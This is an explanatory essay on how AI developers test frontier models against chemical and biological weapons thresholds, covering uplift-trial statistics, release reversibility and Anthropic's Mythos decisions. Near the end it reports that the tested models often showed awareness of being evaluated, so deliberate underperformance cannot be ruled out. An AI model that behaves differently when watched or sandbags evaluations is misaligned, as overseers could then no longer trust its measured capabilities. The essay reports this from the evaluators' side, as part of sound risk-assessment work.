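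The cost ratio is also hard to estimate. A model can exceed a threshold without anyone using it in an attack, so the expected cost of a miss can be far smaller than the losses in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If crossing the threshold added a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, the expected cost of a miss would be $200 million. If a false alarm led to unneeded safeguards that cost $20 million in lost business and delayed research, the ratio would be 10.

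### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "safe"

The estimate in the example is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.4. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the model gives no uplift, because the interval also includes the 10-point threshold. Since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, the data fit an uplift at the threshold exactly as well as they fit no uplift.

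A developer that wants to show a model is below the threshold has to check whether the upper limit of the estimate is below 10 points. Here the one-sided 95% limit is 5 + 1.645 × 3.8 = 11.3 points, so this evidence doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. If the true success rates were 10% without AI and 15% with it, a trial would need about 540 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 10 points, seven times as many as in each of Active Site's groups.

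Some non-significant results are reassuring. Active Site's interval for the full sequence of core tasks ended at 6.9 points, so its trial provided evidence against an uplift of 10 points for its volunteers using mid-2025 models. A significant result can also be reassuring, for example if a very large trial found an uplift of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5. The effect would almost certainly be real, but far below the threshold.

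### Whether a trial is worth the money and the wait

Benchmarks are not clearly cheaper than trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than Luca Righetti's estimate for LAB-Bench but more than his estimate for the VCT. In his post for METR, he also points out that much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models were still worse than experts. Models now pass most expert baselines within months, so a developer that needs that reassurance has to keep paying for new tests. He suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials, or that government institutes could run them.

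The most a developer should pay for a trial depends on the decision it could change. In the example, if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the better choice today is to add the safeguards, at an expected cost of 0.906F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. A perfect trial would remove that expected cost, so it is worth at most 0.906F. A real trial is worth less because its result can be wrong. If F is $20 million, the limit is about $18 million, many times the $1.9 million price of Active Site's trial. If F is only $1 million, even a perfect trial would not be worth that price.

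Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. It also allows itself to skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capabilities, because the results would probably not change its assessment.

Time is a tighter constraint than money, because a trial takes much longer than developers usually wait before a release. But developers have some control over their schedules. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic tested the two models for longer than usual and with new kinds of evaluation. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company then postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay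 a precaution to give the company time to improve its safety and security measures. Six weeks is shorter than Active Site's eight-week laboratory phase, but a team with a laboratory and volunteers ready could run a useful trial in about that time.

### Releases that developers can and can't reverse

Under Righetti's proposal for twice-yearly trials, a dangerous model may be in use for a while before anyone learns that it is dangerous. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the release can be reversed.

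Suppose that unneeded safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit a month, that a dangerous model without safeguards causes an expected loss of 10 units a month, and that trial results will arrive in six months. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can reverse its initial choice when it gets the results. If it releases the model without safeguards and adds them only if the trial finds danger, the expected loss is 60p, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. If it starts with safeguards and drops them if the results are reassuring, the expected loss is 6(1 − p), which is lower when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

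A developer that publishes the model's weights can't add safeguards later. If attackers could use the model for two years, the expected harm from releasing it now is 240p. Waiting six months for the trial means a loss of 6 units, assuming 1 unit per month of delay, so waiting is better if p is above 2.5%. At the 9.4% in the example, the two hosted options have nearly equal expected losses, but the expected harm from releasing the weights immediately is almost four times the loss from waiting. The case for waiting is weaker if people can already download an equally capable model, because the release would then add little harm.

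Access to a hosted model can be restricted and later restored, as happened with Anthropic's models. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable and Mythos over safety concerns, Hindustan Times reports. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that catch more cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 was unavailable until Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Nobody could have withdrawn the models if thousands of people had already downloaded them.

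Even a hosted model's release can't be fully reversed. Attackers keep any advice they received before the safeguards changed, and thieves might copy the weights. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a "significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. A developer with weak security should therefore assess a hosted release partly as if it were publishing the weights.

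### How Anthropic decided about its Mythos models

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require.

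Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, but wrote that it would apply the classification by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, which is sensible if missing a dangerous model does far more harm than a false alarm.

For CB-2, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" in June 2026 and concluded that it fell short. Three pieces of evidence pointed towards the threshold. In the crop-disease exercise, generalists had done as well as specialists. In an automated test, models predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Potentially misleading training data made other models less accurate, but Mythos 5 stayed accurate. Several outside experts said Mythos 5 had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist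 consultant.

However, experts found that the model rarely had new ideas and sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to the impressive results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because only skilled users got the best out of the model. User skill could matter less over time, since Anthropic expected better tools and prompting to fix some of the faults, such as invented citations, and users will gain experience. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it had no physical evidence of whether any of them would work.

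Although Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, it added new filters for advanced biology to Fable 5 and planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities. These safeguards are consistent with that decision. If a model has a 30% chance of being above a threshold, it is more likely to be below, but safeguards are still worthwhile if wrongly omitting them would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as wrongly adding them.

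Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September and kept the expanded safeguards. It called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relied heavily on red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and rate the results. The uplift scale runs from 0 to 4, where 1 is comparable to a junior specialist, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. If the first two ratings were 3s, the chemists' average is 2 with a standard error of 1, which is too imprecise to distinguish a junior specialist's help from a knowledgeable specialist's.

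Independent reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision depends too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people. They wanted more experts, new automated tests and an outside assessment of the evidence Anthropic had not published. They also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. In that test, models design sequences of RNA (a molecule related to DNA) using at most two hours and one million tokens. Anthropic ran a second version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the earlier attempts, but the standard version evidently doesn't show the best the model can do.

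More experts would reduce the noise in these ratings, but without a control group the ratings would still be opinions about uplift. The experts could also share a bias, such as undervaluing help they don't need.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 to everyone else. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. AISI, METR and Frontier Design, which had run the crop-disease exercise, tested the underlying model before release. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in both versions' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also makes deliberate underperformance harder to rule out.

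Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company assesses risk under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and includes thresholds corresponding to CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's policy allows the company to decide on a release without running a trial. So in practice, the choice between benchmarks, expert panels and trials depends heavily on rules that developers have written for themselves.

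### Comparing three testing policies

A developer that relies on benchmarks alone can test every model within days. This approach works well when a model fails even the easy questions, or when the developer will apply its strongest safeguards whatever the score. It doesn't work when nearly every model passes the tests and the safeguards are too burdensome to apply to all of them. It can also fail unnoticed if the benchmark's bias grows, because the developer never compares its predictions with what people achieve.

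Running a trial before each release would catch some of those errors. For a developer with four releases a year, trials at Active Site's price would cost $7.6 million, and each release would wait at least eight weeks. This policy suits the publication of a powerful model's weights, since the developer can't recall them. Participants would need access to modified versions of the model, because attackers could retrain it after downloading it. The policy fails if the trials are too small. If a model's true uplift were 12 points and the threshold 10, a trial with 75 people per arm would put it below the threshold 36% of the time, and the developer might trust that mistaken result more than a benchmark. Trials also add little when a system can carry out an entire attack by itself, as in some cybersecurity tests.

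The compromise is to screen every release with benchmarks and run trials periodically. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million and would not delay any releases. If a trial starts every six months, lasts two months and needs another month of analysis, a dangerous model that passes the benchmarks would be in use for an average of six months, and at most nine, before the result arrived. That may be acceptable for a hosted model with a low risk of misuse. Each trial also gives evaluators a chance to correct the benchmarks.

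Periodic trials are a poor safeguard if the release is irreversible, if serious harm could occur before the next result, or if a new model is suddenly much more capable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government agencies buying advanced AI systems require a new assessment after any material change in performance. A developer could adopt the same rule and bring a trial forward when benchmark scores rise sharply, though this would miss a jump in capability that the benchmarks don't detect.

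The trials also have to involve the right people. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model, since they start with different skills and resources. Even faultless novice trials could provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams.

A trial that finds danger helps only if the developer can respond. In his post for METR, Righetti writes that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, and he urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. If a developer began building safeguards only after a bad result and took four months, a dangerous model would stay in use without them for an average of ten months instead of six.
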